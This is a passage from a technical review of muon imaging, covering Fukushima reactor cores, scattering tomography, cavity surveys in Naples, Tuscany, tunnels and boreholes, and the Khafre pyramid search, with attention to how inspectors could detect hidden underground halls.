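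It is still safe to conclude that most of the fuel is missing from all three cores, because the deficit is much larger than these errors. The heavy material at the bottom of Unit 2's vessel is also hard to dismiss, since its mass was more than four times what was expected from the drawings. At Unit 3, the excess at the bottom was about 55 tonnes, and TEPCO described fuel there as possible but uncertain.

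### What robots and samples have added

The Unit 2 result changed the widely held view, suggested by earlier studies, that most of the fuel had melted through the pressure vessel (Asahi Shimbun, *New study on Fukushima reactor shows most fuel was contained*, 2016). In January 2018 a camera on a telescopic arm photographed what was probably melted fuel on the containment floor under Unit 2's vessel, so at least some had escaped. The uncertainty in the mass at the bottom of the vessel was nearly 60 tonnes, so tens of tonnes could have fallen through without contradicting the muon measurement.

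The telescopes could not have found that debris, because they stood on the ground and the floor is below ground level. The Nagoya team considered lowering films into boreholes to image further down.

At Unit 3, an underwater robot photographed material that had melted and solidified beneath the pressure vessel in July 2017, while the muon telescope was still collecting data. At Unit 1, robots in 2022 and 2023 found deposits on the containment floor and bare steel bars where concrete had disappeared from the structure that supports the vessel. These pictures fit the muon finding that the fuel had left the cores, but they do not show how much fuel ended up in each place.

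TEPCO removed the first sample of debris from Unit 2 in November 2024 and another in April 2025. Together they weighed less than a gram, which is too little to test a muon estimate of 160 tonnes, but they can show what the debris is made of. This matters because transmission muography measures only mass, so some of the 160 tonnes could be steel that melted along with the fuel.

In October 2025, TEPCO was still looking for ways to reach the fuel. Its *Investigation Results for the inside of the Unit 3 Personal Access Lock* (2025) describes a remote survey of one room at Unit 3 to find out whether it could provide another route for full-scale fuel removal. A thorough check of the masses estimated from muon imaging will probably have to wait until the removal is well advanced.

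### How scattering tomography works

Scattering tomography can do what transmission cannot, and distinguish uranium from steel or concrete. The deflections that nuclei give a muon are random and mostly tiny, but a thick object causes a great many of them. The muon's final change of direction, seen in one plane, follows roughly a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of

θ₀ = (13.6 MeV / βcp) × √(x / X₀)

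Here p is the muon's momentum, βc is its speed (β is almost 1 for a fast muon), x is the thickness of the material and X₀ is the material's radiation length, the distance over which a fast electron loses about 63% of its energy to radiation. This form leaves out a small correction. Some physicists, including Yu, Pan and colleagues (2025) in *Improving Muon Scattering Tomography Performance With A Muon Momentum Measurement Scheme*, use 15 MeV instead of 13.6. This makes every angle about a tenth larger but doesn't change comparisons between materials.

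For a single element, Yu and colleagues give the radiation length in centimetres as

X₀ = 716.4 A / [ρ Z(Z + 1) ln(287/√Z)]

where A is the mass number, ρ the density in g/cm³ and Z the atomic number, the number of protons in the nucleus. Heavy elements have short radiation lengths mainly because of the factor Z(Z + 1). A nucleus with more protons deflects muons more strongly, and the effect grows roughly as the square of its charge. The formula gives about 1.8 cm for iron and 0.3 cm for uranium metal. Uranium dioxide, the material of reactor fuel, comes to about 0.6 cm and concrete to nearly 12 cm.

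A muon with a momentum of 3 GeV/c typically turns by about 4 milliradians in 10 cm of concrete and by about 18 milliradians in the same thickness of uranium dioxide. Density accounts for only part of this difference. If a muon crosses equal masses of the two materials, the uranium dioxide still adds about four times as much to the square of the deflection. Transmission imaging does not benefit from this extra scattering, because a muon loses a broadly similar amount of energy in a gram of either material.

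Recording a muon's track takes at least two detector layers on each side of the object. Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States introduced a simple method for turning the incoming and outgoing tracks into an image, which treats the whole deflection as if it had happened at one point. The computer extends both tracks into the object, finds where they come closest to each other, and assigns the deflection to the midpoint between them. It then divides the object into small cubes and calculates the average squared deflection in each. Cubes with large values probably contain heavy elements. Because the tracks come closest at a particular depth, even one pair of detectors gives some three-dimensional information.

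The main complication is that a muon's deflection depends on its momentum as well as the material. A slow muon in concrete can be deflected as much as a fast one in uranium, but most systems do not measure each muon's momentum and instead assume an average of 3 to 4 GeV/c. Yu and colleagues simulated an alternative that sorts muons into broad momentum groups, using detectors that emit light only when a particle exceeds a certain speed. Two such detectors made the image of a tungsten block noticeably sharper, and four gave almost all the possible improvement.

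Needing detectors on both sides also limits where a team can use the method. *Low Contrast Absorber Localization in Heat Pipe Microreactors* (2026), a simulation study of very small reactors, estimates that detectors above and below a reactor would collect data more than three times as fast as detectors at its sides, but nobody could put a large detector under the reactors at Fukushima.

### The Los Alamos proposal

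Soon after the accident, physicists at Los Alamos proposed using muon scattering at Fukushima. In *Cosmic Ray Radiography of the Damaged Cores of the Fukushima Reactors* (2012), Borozdin, Greene and colleagues simulated a reactor similar to Unit 1 with a 50 m² detector on each side of the building, one higher than the other. Half a metre of concrete would protect the detectors from gamma rays.

In the simulation, the core became visible after about 10 hours. After four days, a comparison with an intact core revealed a hole 1 m across, about 1% of the core. After six weeks, both the hole and the missing material, which the physicists had placed at the bottom of the vessel, were clear. With transmission, the core appeared after four days, but only when compared with a simulated reactor that had no core. The hole did not appear even after six weeks, because walls and other parts of the building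 showed up as strongly as the core did.

The simulated detectors measured position and angle perfectly, so real ones would have taken longer. The simulated detectors were also very large. By the physicists' scaling, detectors of one square metre would need 50 times as long, so 10 hours would become three weeks and six weeks would become almost six years.

In *Imaging Fukushima Daiichi reactors with muons*, Miyadera and colleagues (2013) predicted that a few months of measurement would show where the fuel was. They called muon scattering "the best and probably the only way" to find out in the near future. Their evidence included tests on a mock-up and a university research reactor, and a simulation, reproduced in Physics Today, of a core that had lost 70% of its fuel.

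*Muon trackers for imaging a nuclear reactor* describes a pair of trackers, each 7.2 m square, that Toshiba, Los Alamos and the US company Decision Sciences developed. According to Miyadera's *Fukushima Daiichi Muon Imaging*, Toshiba had assembled and tested both by 2015, and the plan was to install one in Unit 2's turbine building and the other in front of the reactor building.

TEPCO chose transmission for Unit 2 instead, explaining in March 2016 that it had already worked at Unit 1. Cost and access probably mattered too. The magazine of the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan reports that Japan's government had no way to fund an American laboratory on that scale, and that Los Alamos could not get the detailed drawings it needed. The trackers could tolerate only 50 microsieverts an hour, half the dose rate outside Unit 2, so they would have needed shielding. KEK's telescope weighed 270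 kg and had to be set up in only one place.

The published surveys proved the Los Alamos physicists wrong that scattering was the only method that would work, but did not disprove what they had said about the limits of transmission. The transmission surveys had an uncertainty of 20 or 30 tonnes, or 12 to 19% of a core, while in simulation scattering revealed a change of 1%. Transmission was still precise enough to answer TEPCO's first question, which was whether most of the fuel had gone.

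Scattering may still be useful at Fukushima, on a smaller scale. TEPCO will need to know how much uranium is in each container of debris, a problem similar to checking casks of spent fuel. AIP's *Cosmic-ray muons to help evaluate radioactive materials in nuclear fuel debris* (2025) reports work on this by Miyadera and colleagues, and slides from Toshiba (2026) show a prototype in which a container sits between two trackers.

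### A French reactor in three dimensions

CEA physicists, whose gas telescopes had detected the large void at Giza, later used transmission alone to make a three-dimensional image of a whole reactor, the retired G2 at Marcoule in southern France. Sébastien Procureur and colleagues completed the reconstruction in March 2022 and published it in *Science Advances* in 2023.

Each telescope had four gas detectors, according to *3D imaging of a nuclear reactor using muography measurements with Micromegas detectors* (Lefevre, Gomez and colleagues, 2023). *3D reconstruction of the G2 nuclear reactor of CEA Marcoule*, a dataset that Procureur and Pomarède released in 2022, includes nine images taken from positions around and under the reactor, and the density maps calculated from them. World Nuclear News reports in *Team uses muography to create 3D image of reactor* that a few days of counting per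 image gave a reasonably good reconstruction. The physicists found that a limited number of views was enough to show the reactor's main parts and their positions.

That resolution is modest, but it suits an inspector who wants to check a building against its plans. A hospital scanner takes hundreds of views, but nine may be enough when the parts are large and differ greatly in density. The positions underneath the reactor also mattered because they gave the team steep views through all of it, which nobody could get at Fukushima. The physicists later imaged G2's neighbour, G3, to check its structure and look for anomalies (*3D Reconstruction of a Nuclear Reactor by Muon Tomography*, 2025).

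### Why a hidden hall is harder to find

The analysts at Fukushima knew which part of the image the core occupied, so they only had to decide whether that part was dark. Inspectors searching for an undeclared hall would have to examine every direction, hundreds in all, and allow for excess muon counts that arise by chance.

The analysts also had drawings of the building, which TEPCO had no reason to falsify. At a declared site, the plans come from the state under inspection, and inspectors want to know whether they are complete. Most of a mountain does not appear on any plan. The mass errors at Fukushima are discouraging because they arose even though engineers had recorded the building's materials and dimensions. A hall might still stand out as a local excess of muons, but inspectors should expect only a rough estimate of its size.

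TEPCO wanted the answer as much as the physicists did and helped install the telescopes. The KEK group was able to move one of the Unit 1 telescopes to get another view. A state with something to hide could limit inspectors to positions where a declared hall or a thick ridge blocked the view, much as the storage pool confused the northern view of Unit 1.

Fuel changes the opacity of a muon's path much more than a void of the same size does. A metre of solid uranium dioxide adds about 1,100 g/cm² of opacity, while a metre of empty space in standard rock removes 265 g/cm². The fuel was also surrounded by less material than a deep underground hall would be. An intact core made up about a quarter of the opacity along a typical line through the building, whereas a 10 m hall would change the opacity of 300 m of rock by only 3.3%.

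## Mines, tunnels and boreholes: detectors placed under the target

In a mine or tunnel, a team can put the detector underneath the rock it wants to examine, whereas the telescopes at Fukushima had to be placed to the side of the reactors. Muons then arrive steeply, and the surrounding rock stops most of the stray particles that spoiled the images of Etna. An inspector working in a declared hall would have the same advantages. Most such surveys have taken place under 10 to 50 m of rock or soil, much less than a site inside a mountain might have.

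### Hidden cavities under Naples

Mount Echia is a hill about 60 m high in Naples. Over many centuries, people have dug cisterns, quarries and tunnels into its tuff, a soft volcanic rock, and explorers are still finding them. *Imaging of underground cavities with cosmic-ray muons from observations at Mt. Echia* describes a first muon survey, made with a one-square-metre scintillator detector in a cavity under some 40 m of tuff. The detector recorded about 14 million muons in 26 days. Known cavities overhead began to appear within the first five hours.

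To calculate how many muons to expect through solid rock, the physicists needed the density of the tuff. Dry tuff from the area has a density of 1.0 to 1.2 g/cm³, but the rock in the hill contains water, and the buildings on top also stop muons. The physicists picked five parts of the image with unusually few muons, assumed that the rock there was solid, and adjusted the density until the calculation matched the count. This gave 1.71 g/cm³, with an error of 2.5%, almost entirely because they knew the thickness of the rock only to within about a metre.

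If inspectors calibrated a detector this way, a void in one of the chosen directions would make the rock seem less dense than it is. The expected count would then be too high in every direction, which would help conceal other voids.

The image also contained extra muons from directions where no plan showed a cavity. Cimmino, Baccani and colleagues (2019), in *3D Muography for the Search of Hidden Cavities*, added two more positions to find out what was there:

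| Position | Detector | Days | Muons recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the 2017 survey) | 1 m × 1 m, facing up | 26 | 14 million |
| B | 1 m × 1 m, facing up | 8 | 5 million |
| C | 40 cm × 40 cm, tilted towards the suspected cavity | 50 | 5 million |

For each direction, the team divided the measured count by the count expected through solid rock. It marked a direction as a possible void if the ratio was above about 1.5, which would happen less than 2.5% of the time in solid rock. It then added neighbouring directions with a ratio above about 1.4, which would happen 16% of the time in solid rock. The team counted a point inside the hill as part of a void only if it lay in a marked direction from all three positions.

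The result was a sloping cavity about 7 m long, 4 m wide and 3 to 4 m high. When the team tested the method on a simulated spherical void 6 m across, the reconstruction had a false rim extending about 1 m beyond the sphere, especially on top. All three detectors were well below the void, so they measured its upper boundary poorly.

If the ratios for solid rock follow a bell curve, the two thresholds imply an average of about 1.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. The average is probably above 1 because the team had measured the density in the directions with the fewest muons. The spread matters more because uneven rock can hide small voids. The 2017 survey's estimated detection limit was a 1.5 m void in 50 m of rock, which would raise the count by only about 5%. To stand out from a spread of 15%, a void under 40 m of tuff has to be about 5 m long on the muon's path.

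Nobody had entered the cavity when Cimmino and colleagues published their result. Explorers had found a lower chamber blocked by debris, which suggested an empty space above it, but they could not reach that space from the top or the sides. Ground-penetrating radar, which reached only about 3 m, did not detect it. Muon measurements from three viewpoints agree, which is good evidence that a void exists, though its exact shape remains unconfirmed.

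A different group found another unknown chamber in Naples, in an ancient cemetery about 10 m below street level. Tioukov, Morishima and colleagues counted muons for several weeks with detectors at a depth of 18 m (*Hidden chamber discovery in the underground Hellenistic necropolis of Neapolis by muography*, 2023).

### The Temperino mine

At the Temperino mine in Tuscany, physicists could compare a muon image of a void with its true shape, which a laser scanner had already measured. The mine has tunnels on six levels, some dating from Etruscan times. The void, called the Gran Cava, lies above the tunnel that tourists use and is about 40 m long and 6 to 7 m wide and high.

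For *Three-dimensional muon imaging of cavities inside the Temperino mine (Italy)* (2022), Borselli, Beni and colleagues used the same small detector that had stood at position C in Naples. They placed it at three points in the tourist tunnel, under roughly 50 m of rock and about 20 m below the Gran Cava. In about 60 days, it recorded some 2 million muon tracks. It detected one muon every two seconds, compared with 22 a second under the open sky.

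The Gran Cava appeared as a region with an average density below 2.0 to 2.2 g/cm³, compared with 2.41 to 3.08 g/cm³ for rock samples from the tunnel. The images also showed two voids that were not on the mine's maps, about 15 m and 7 m above the detector. Cave explorers who searched for them found signs of both, but mud and fallen rock blocked the entrances.

From one of the three positions, the match with these voids was less clear, probably because dense ore lay in the same directions. The ore, called skarn, has a density of 3.08 g/cm³, compared with 2.70 g/cm³ for the surrounding marble. A cavity 6.5 m high in marble removes about 1,760 g/cm² from a muon's path, and replacing 46 m of marble with skarn would add about the same amount. The skarn bodies at Temperino are a few tens of metres thick, so they could offset much of a void's effect on measurements from one direction.

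### From muon counts to a density map

Marking directions as void or rock works for a few caves with sharp edges. Inversion uses more of the information in the counts, because it tries to find the density at every point in the rock. The analyst divides the rock into blocks and assumes that each has a single density. A muon's path crosses some of these blocks, and its opacity is the sum of the length in each block multiplied by that block's density. Qi and colleagues write all these sums as one equation:

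Lρ = X

L is a table of path lengths, with a row for each line of sight and a column for each block. The analyst can calculate L from the detector's position and a survey of the ground surface. ρ lists the unknown densities, and X lists the opacities the analyst worked out from the muon counts. Solving the equation for ρ gives the density map.

A small example shows why this is difficult. Suppose four blocks, each 10 m wide and 10 m high, are stacked two wide and two high. Detector A is under the middle of the left column, and detector B is under the middle of the right column. Each counts muons arriving from straight overhead and along one slanting line through the lower block of its own column and the upper block of the other. The upper left block is a void, and the other three are standard rock.

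| Line of sight | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right | Measured opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, straight up | 10 m | 0 | 10 m | 0 | 2,650 g/cm² |
| A, slanting right | 0 | 11.2 m | 11.2 m | 0 | 5,930 g/cm² |
| B, straight up | 0 | 10 m | 0 | 10 m | 5,300 g/cm² |
| B, slanting left | 11.2 m | 0 | 0 | 11.2 m | 2,960 g/cm² |

The path lengths in the middle of this table are L, and the last column is X. The four measurements cannot determine the four densities, because every line crosses one upper block and one lower block for equal distances. Adding some density t to both upper blocks and subtracting it from both lower ones changes none of the four opacities. The upper left block could therefore have density t, the upper right 2.65 + t, and each lower block 2.65 − t. The true value is t = 0, but any value from 0 to 2.65 g/cm³ fits the data perfectly. Counting for longer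 would not help, because the measurements in this example are already exact.

Many computer methods reach an answer by repeated correction. Suppose the computer starts with 2.65 g/cm³ in every block. For A's vertical line it predicts 5,300 g/cm², twice the measured value. That measurement doesn't show which of the two blocks is too dense, so the computer lowers both to about 1.33. It then corrects the blocks on the next line, and cycles through all four lines until the predictions match the measurements. The densities settle at 0.66 in the upper left block, 3.31 in the upper right, and 1.99 in both lower blocks. Some of the missing mass has moved down the lines of sight towards the detectors, an effect physicists call smearing.

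A third detector could resolve the ambiguity if it had a line of sight through the upper blocks that missed the lower ones. That requires either a tunnel at a higher level or muons from near the horizon, which are scarce. For the same reason, a row of detectors along one tunnel locates a void well from side to side but poorly in height. At Temperino, the image made by combining data from the three positions stretched the Gran Cava vertically because the positions were too close together.

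Real inversions have many more unknowns than measurements. A volume of rock 100 m long, 100 m wide and 50 m high contains 500,000 blocks of one cubic metre. A detector that views everything within 60 degrees of the vertical can divide that view into only about 1,100 patches 3 degrees wide, so five detectors would supply about 5,700 measurements.

Qi and colleagues simulated five detectors 50 m below three boxes, each 25 m wide, one containing air, one lead and one copper ore. The detectors were 30 cm square and counted muons for the equivalent of two months. A standard iterative method found all three boxes but also produced a large false patch of dense material under the lead. An algorithm that the team later used in China's TianQin tunnel made this patch much smaller.

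Back-projection can estimate the distance to a void from a single position. It works rather like a pair of eyes, since muons that hit opposite edges of the detector come from the void at slightly different angles. The computer extends every track upwards and records where it crosses a horizontal plane at height z. The extra muons from the void form a patch of width w on that plane. Seen from the middle of the detector, the patch has an angular width of

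λ = 2 tan⁻¹(w / 2z)

The computer repeats this for planes at different heights, which in effect focuses the image. The angular width is smallest when the plane touches the bottom of the void, because the tracks are more spread out above and below that height.

The difference in width can be small. For a void 6.5 m wide and 20 m above a 40 cm detector, the patch is about 6% wider in angle on a plane at 10 m, and 3% wider on a plane at 40 m, than on a plane at the void's height. The method therefore needs many muons and accurate tracks.

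Borselli and colleagues used back-projection from one detector position to find the underside of the Gran Cava, then calculated how much air lay above it from the missing opacity. The resulting shape differed from the laser scan by less than a metre almost everywhere, except around the entrance and a collapsed part of the roof. This was a considerably closer match than they had achieved by combining the three positions.

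Borselli and colleagues state that back-projection works only if the void is closer than the detector's width divided by its angular error in radians. Their detector is 40 cm wide and has an error of 0.007 radians, which gives a limit of 57 m. The rock also deflects muons, which shortens that range. With the typical deflections of 12 to 20 milliradians that Lesparre and colleagues calculated, a detector would have to be 1.2 to 2 m wide to locate a hall 100 m away. Qi and colleagues point out that back-projection also doesn't produce a density for each block.

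Other information can make up for missing viewpoints. In the four-block example, the analyst might know that nothing in the rock is denser than 2.65 g/cm³. The upper right block then cannot have a density of 2.65 + t unless t is zero, so only the correct map is left. But this assumption would be wrong at Temperino, where skarn is denser than standard rock.

Volcanologists often assume that neighbouring blocks have similar densities. Cimmino and colleagues consider this suitable for gradual changes in rock but not for caves, because it blurs sharp edges. The seed algorithm instead starts from places where the analyst already suspects an unusual density. For a declared site, inspectors could assume that every block is either rock or air and that every void is at least the size of a hall. That would sharpen the image, but it could also make a large body of slightly lighter rock look like a smaller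 hall.

One way to test an inversion is to reconstruct something that surveyors have already measured. In *3D Cosmic Ray Muon Tomography from an Underground Tunnel*, Guardincerri, Rowe and colleagues (2017) used muon counts from four places in a tunnel at Los Alamos to reconstruct the ground surface. Over much of the volume, the reconstructed surface was within 4 m of the real one, which was the limit of the method's resolution. The densities also agreed with early results from gravity measurements. A 10 m hall is larger than this margin, but the ground surface is an easier target because it has only air above it.

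### Shafts and rivers above tunnels

Victorian engineers often sank several shafts along a railway tunnel's route so they could dig from many points at once. They later covered some of these shafts, and not all of them appear in surviving records. Thompson, Stowell and colleagues (*Muon tomography for railway tunnel imaging*, 2020) carried a portable muon tracker through a British tunnel and scanned everything above it, taking only about half an hour per scan. They found a previously unknown void, which the railway authorities later confirmed.

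Half an hour can be enough because a shaft is long in the direction that muons travel. Suppose a detector of one square metre is under 20 m of standard rock, directly below a shaft that is 2 m across and open for the upper 10 m. By the flux curve used earlier for the hall, about 90 muons would arrive from the direction of the shaft in half an hour if the rock were solid. With the shaft, about 230 would arrive, an excess of 14 sigma.

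An undeclared site may have ventilation or access shafts like this, and they could be easier to find than its halls. But inspectors would need a detector almost directly under a narrow shaft, because muons that cross it at an angle pass through only a few metres less rock.

A survey in the Chinese city of Hefei was less successful. *A mobile high spatial-resolution Muography instrument based on large-area Micromegas detectors* (2025) describes about 300 hours of counting in a metro tunnel, 18 m below ground, with the detector tilted towards a river overhead. The riverbed was about 7 m lower than the surrounding ground, but the river had no significant effect on the image. If the channel was full of water and the soil had a density of 1.9 g/cm³, the river reduced the mass overhead by as much as an air gap of about 3 m would. The team counted plenty of muons, so the cause was more likely an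 error in the expected count or a poor viewing angle.

### A detector inside a tunnelling machine

Tunnel builders want to find voids before they reach them, but a tunnelling machine does not stay in one place for weeks. A team from Lanzhou University tried muon imaging from a moving machine on Line 25 of the Shenzhen metro. Lanzhou University (2025) reports that the machine began work in July 2025 on a section passing under a commercial district and beside the bridge piers of another metro line.

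*Application of Muography in Geological Monitoring During Shield Tunneling* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes measurements over 737 m of tunnel, lined with 492 concrete rings. The tunnelling machine advanced 1.5 m at a time and then stopped to install a ring. Because a full cycle often took only three or four hours, the team used all the muons from each cycle and treated them as if the detector had stayed where the machine stopped to install the ring. This introduced a position error of up to about 1.5 m. Lines of sight from successive rings crossed in the ground above, so the team could use inversion to build a three-dimensional map.

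Slides by Cai, Su and colleagues (2026) show two detectors, one about 4.5 m behind the cutting face and the other 15 m further back. Each had four scintillator layers 50 cm square, weighed about 100 kg and used no more than 30 W. Both were tilted forward so the team could examine ground 8 to 15 m ahead of the machine as well as above it.

Such short counts were possible because the tunnel was shallow. Under 10 m of soil, a detector this size would record roughly 200 muons in 3.6 hours from a patch of sky 3 degrees wide. A 3 m air gap would raise that count by about 40%, an excess of about six sigma. Under 100 m of standard rock, the muon flux would be about 60 times lower.

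The buildings overhead caused more difficulty than the number of muons. A tower block stops muons much as a hill does, so if the model omits it or gives it the wrong height, the reconstructed image shows false dense or light patches in the ground below. The team first modelled the soil layers and buildings from drawings and storey counts. The drawings often lacked exact heights, so the team used muon counts from several positions to estimate each building's height and average density. They also adjusted the calculation to match the measured counts in directions where they expected nothing unusual.

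Cai and colleagues found that a building's height had little effect on counts of muons arriving well away from the vertical, because these enter through the walls without passing through the top floors. The building's density still mattered. Some of the buildings were under construction, so the team had to update the model as construction progressed. At a declared site, new buildings or heaps of excavated rock above a hall could also cause errors if inspectors did not survey the surface again.

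The main find was a low-density region of 27.6 m³, 3 to 3.5 m above the tunnel. Workers opened a manhole and confirmed a cavity where several pipelines met. The site drawings already showed the junction, so this was a check against a known feature. The inversion gave the region a density of 1.73 to 1.76 g/cm³, far above that of air, so either the cavity was smaller than 27.6 m³ or the inversion had spread its missing mass into the surrounding soil.

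The known pipes provide a better measure of accuracy. One storm drain was 2.2 m wide and 2.59 m above the tunnel, and the muon map showed it as about 2.5 m wide and 2.3 m above. A sewage pipe no more than 80 cm wide appeared about 7 m wide. The map could therefore measure a large pipe close to the tunnel to within a few tens of centimetres, but it showed little more than the presence of a small one. Cai and colleagues used statistical tests on resampled data to estimate that the smallest detectable cavity was 1 m³.

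### Boreholes as a way to get underneath

If there is no tunnel below the place of interest, a team can drill a hole and lower a detector into it. It is difficult to fit a detector that measures the muons' direction into a hole about 10 cm wide. *A borehole muon detector with SiPM-on-tile technology* (Arratia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 earlier designs, the first from 1981. Most are between 9 and 25 cm wide, and several exist only as patents or simulations.

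One early prototype came from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, which wanted to monitor carbon dioxide stored underground. It was 5 inches (13 cm) wide and about 2 feet (60 cm) long, according to *Muon detector important for imaging and monitoring carbon dioxide storage sites* (2017), and contained 90 scintillator rods in crossed layers. The laboratory tested it successfully underground in May 2016, then sent it to a tunnel at Los Alamos to count muons for two months beside two much larger detectors.

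Arratia and colleagues designed a narrower detector, 8 cm wide and 140 cm long, to fit a common size of exploration borehole. It has 64 square scintillator tiles arranged on four sides of a long frame, each 5 cm wide and with its own silicon light sensor. A muon that passes through the frame triggers one tile on the way in and another on the way out, and the positions of the two tiles give its direction. Earlier designs needed either several layers of scintillator, which made them wider, or very precise timing.

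The detector can record muons that arrive from any compass direction at 5 to 60 degrees from the vertical. In simulations it measured a muon's angle from the vertical to between 1.5 and 4 degrees. The compass direction is less accurate, and beyond about 45 degrees from the vertical the large tiles make some tracks ambiguous. Scintillator detectors in tunnels measure angles to better than 1 degree. By late 2025 the physicists had tested one tile with real muons, and it detected more than 96% of them. They had not measured the accuracy of a complete detector or lowered one into a borehole.

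In a vertical hole, this detector cannot record muons from directly overhead, so the hole has to pass beside a suspected hall and continue below it. If the hole is 50 m to one side, muons that pass through the hall reach the detector within 60 degrees of the vertical only if the detector is at least 29 m lower than the hall. Drillers can also bore sideways under a target, as the Pacific Northwest laboratory proposed for carbon dioxide stores.

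A muon detector at the bottom of a borehole can reveal voids across a circle about 170 m wide 50 m above it, although few muons arrive from the edges. Without the detector, the hole tests only the rock it passes through. The drill cores also provide the density of the local rock.

The drawback of a narrow detector is its small area. The tiles present roughly 300 cm², about one thirtieth of a square metre, to muons arriving at 45 degrees. In the earlier example of a hall 50 m to one side, under 100 m of rock, a tilted one-square-metre detector would reach five sigma in about six and a half hours. The borehole detector would need about nine days, or more than four months under 200 m of rock. Arratia and colleagues designed the units to be stacked, and five in the same hole would reduce the nine days to about two.

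Inspectors would have more choice of detector in a narrow passage. Ahmadi, Tytgat and colleagues are developing gas detectors 16 to 28 cm square for confined underground places (*Sealed, Lightweight gRPC-Based Muon Telescopes for Muography Applications*, 2026). Most gas detectors need a continuous supply of fresh gas, which is awkward to provide in a tunnel. One prototype ran sealed in the laboratory for more than two years with occasional refills, and detected about 80 to 85% of the muons that crossed it.

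## Two searches that found no void: Khafre's pyramid and the TianQin tunnel

An inspector who puts a muon detector in a declared hall usually hopes to find no void. But an image without a void is evidence of solid rock only if a void would have shown up in it, and the survey team has to demonstrate that separately. Luis Alvarez's team demonstrated it for part of Khafre's pyramid in the 1960s. A 2025 survey in China's TianQin tunnel also found no void, but there is much less evidence that it could have detected one.

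### The detector under Khafre's pyramid

Khafre's pyramid is almost as large as the Great Pyramid of his father Khufu, but its stonework contains no known rooms. The Belzoni Chamber lies just below the base, near the centre. Alvarez suspected that the pyramid also had upper chambers, which Khafre's architects had hidden better than Khufu's had. In 1967 physicists from Cairo and the University of California installed a detector in the Belzoni Chamber to look for them.

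*Search for Hidden Chambers in the Pyramids* (Alvarez, Anderson and colleagues, 1970) describes two spark chambers, each 1.8 m square, one 30 cm above the other. A spark chamber is a gas-filled box containing fine wires. A passing muon sets off a spark, and the wires nearest the spark give the muon's position. Iron 1.2 m thick under the spark chambers stopped slow muons, which the limestone would have deflected most.

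The detector recorded more than a million muons over several months, starting in early 1968. They had passed through an average of about 100 m of limestone. The team discarded muons that arrived while the spark chambers were working badly or that hit too close to the edge of a counter, which left 650,000. It sorted these by direction into patches 3 degrees wide and compared the count in each patch with a computer prediction for a solid pyramid.

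At this depth the number of surviving muons is roughly proportional to 1/X², where X is the thickness of rock. A chamber 5 m high removes 5% of the rock along a 100 m path and so raises the count by about 10%. A typical patch contained 1,600 muons, with a chance variation of 40, or 2.5%. The chamber would therefore produce an excess of about four sigma in every patch it filled.

### Testing whether a chamber would have shown

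The team first looked for features it knew were there. Muons that enter a face of the pyramid 10 m from one of its four sloping edges cross 2.3 m less limestone than muons that enter at the edge itself, so about 5% more of them reach the detector. This is half the effect of a typical chamber, and the edges are further from the detector than any chamber could be. The edges still appeared clearly, as did the cap of smooth casing stones that survives near the top.

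The physicists then tested whether they would have detected a room like Khufu's King's Chamber, which is about 10 m long, 5 m wide and nearly 6 m high. They could not add a chamber to the real pyramid, so they changed the prediction. They simulated a pyramid with such a chamber 40 m above the detector, filled with material twice as dense as limestone. The simulation predicted too few muons from that direction, so the real counts exceeded the prediction by about as much as they would have if the real pyramid had been hollow there. Because the test used real counts, it included the detector's actual faults and chance variations.

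The imitation chamber stood out plainly. A few adjacent patches would have shown an excess of five or six sigma, according to *Locating Chambers in an Egyptian Pyramid Using Cosmic Ray Muons* (Lynch, 1973), a later account by a member of the team. No patch differed from the prediction for a solid pyramid by as much as four sigma, which is strong evidence against a King's Chamber in the region the detector covered.

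Finding no void in Khafre's pyramid is much weaker evidence against smaller spaces. A corridor like the one behind the north face of Khufu's pyramid, 2 m square and 9 m long, would fill about four patches if it were horizontal and 40 m above the detector. It would raise the count in each patch by 4%, or 1.6 sigma. Even an analyst who knew which four patches to combine would get an excess of only about three sigma. In a search of some 750 usable patches, the corridor would probably go unnoticed.

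### False chambers and an invented correction

Several apparent discoveries disappeared during the analysis. In April 1968 the counts suggested a chamber so large that the pyramid should have collapsed into it. According to Forrest, who corresponded with Alvarez about it, the team traced the result within about three days to an error in how the computer catalogued the muons. Another apparent chamber disappeared when the physicists used more accurate dimensions for the detector and the pyramid. A streak of unusually low muon counts on the north side of the image came from gaps between sections of the detector, which the team had built in pieces to fit through the narrow passages.

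These corrections were legitimate, but a team that keeps adjusting its model until nothing unusual remains could also adjust away a real void. Alvarez and colleagues made about 40 fits to the data. In the last ones they had to assume that the detector's sensitivity varied smoothly from north to south, and they acknowledged that they had "invented" this variation to make the analysis work. They had some grounds for it, because two different parts of the spark chambers needed different amounts of correction, and a smooth correction cannot hide a compact chamber 40 m away.

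However, it could hide a void immediately above the Belzoni Chamber, because such a void would fill a large part of the detector's view and change the count gradually across it. The team tested whether a nearby cavity could explain the north–south variation and found that it could not. *Electromagnetic Sounder Experiments at the Pyramids of Giza* still lists a chamber very close to Belzoni's among those the method could miss.

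The overall fit gives an idea of the remaining errors. The team added up the squared differences between measured and predicted counts, each in units of sigma. Chance alone would give a total of about 750, one for each usable patch. Early fits gave nearly 3,000, and an aerial survey of the pyramid's surface helped reduce that to about 1,400. The final figure was 905. The excess over 750 corresponds to an additional error of about 1% in each patch, which is small compared with the 10% effect of a chamber.

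### The other 81% of the pyramid

The detector was sensitive enough only within a cone extending 35 degrees from the vertical. This cone contains 19% of the pyramid's volume, including most of the upper part but little of the wide lower part. At a height of 20 m, where the Queen's Chamber lies in Khufu's pyramid, the cone is 28 m across, while Khafre's pyramid is about 185 m across.

In *Chephren pyramid*, a letter to Physics Today, Trower (2013) objected to a statement that Alvarez had found nothing (Chephren is another name for Khafre). Trower wrote that the team had found that there were no undiscovered chambers. The distinction matters to an inspector, but Trower's claim is too broad. Lynch more carefully pointed out that the first result ruled out a sizeable chamber only where the team had looked.

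The team then looked elsewhere. *Modern Science and Ancient Egypt* (Friendly, 1973) reports that work resumed in November 1972 with a detector that could turn towards each side of the pyramid for several months at a time. One run recorded 380,000 muons from the north-east, at angles low enough to show the shadow of the neighbouring Great Pyramid. In May 1973 Caltech's magazine reported that the newest image showed a slightly darker area about halfway up one side, but the team still had to test whether it was due to chance.

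Barakat and colleagues, who tried radar at Giza in 1974, wrote that the low-angle measurements had ruled out a chamber beyond reasonable doubt in the rest of the pyramid above the bedrock. Their source was a newspaper article. They gave no muon counts, coverage or simulated chamber for these directions, so an outsider can check the negative result for the first 19% of the pyramid much better than for the other 81%. The measurements could not cover the bedrock below the detector.

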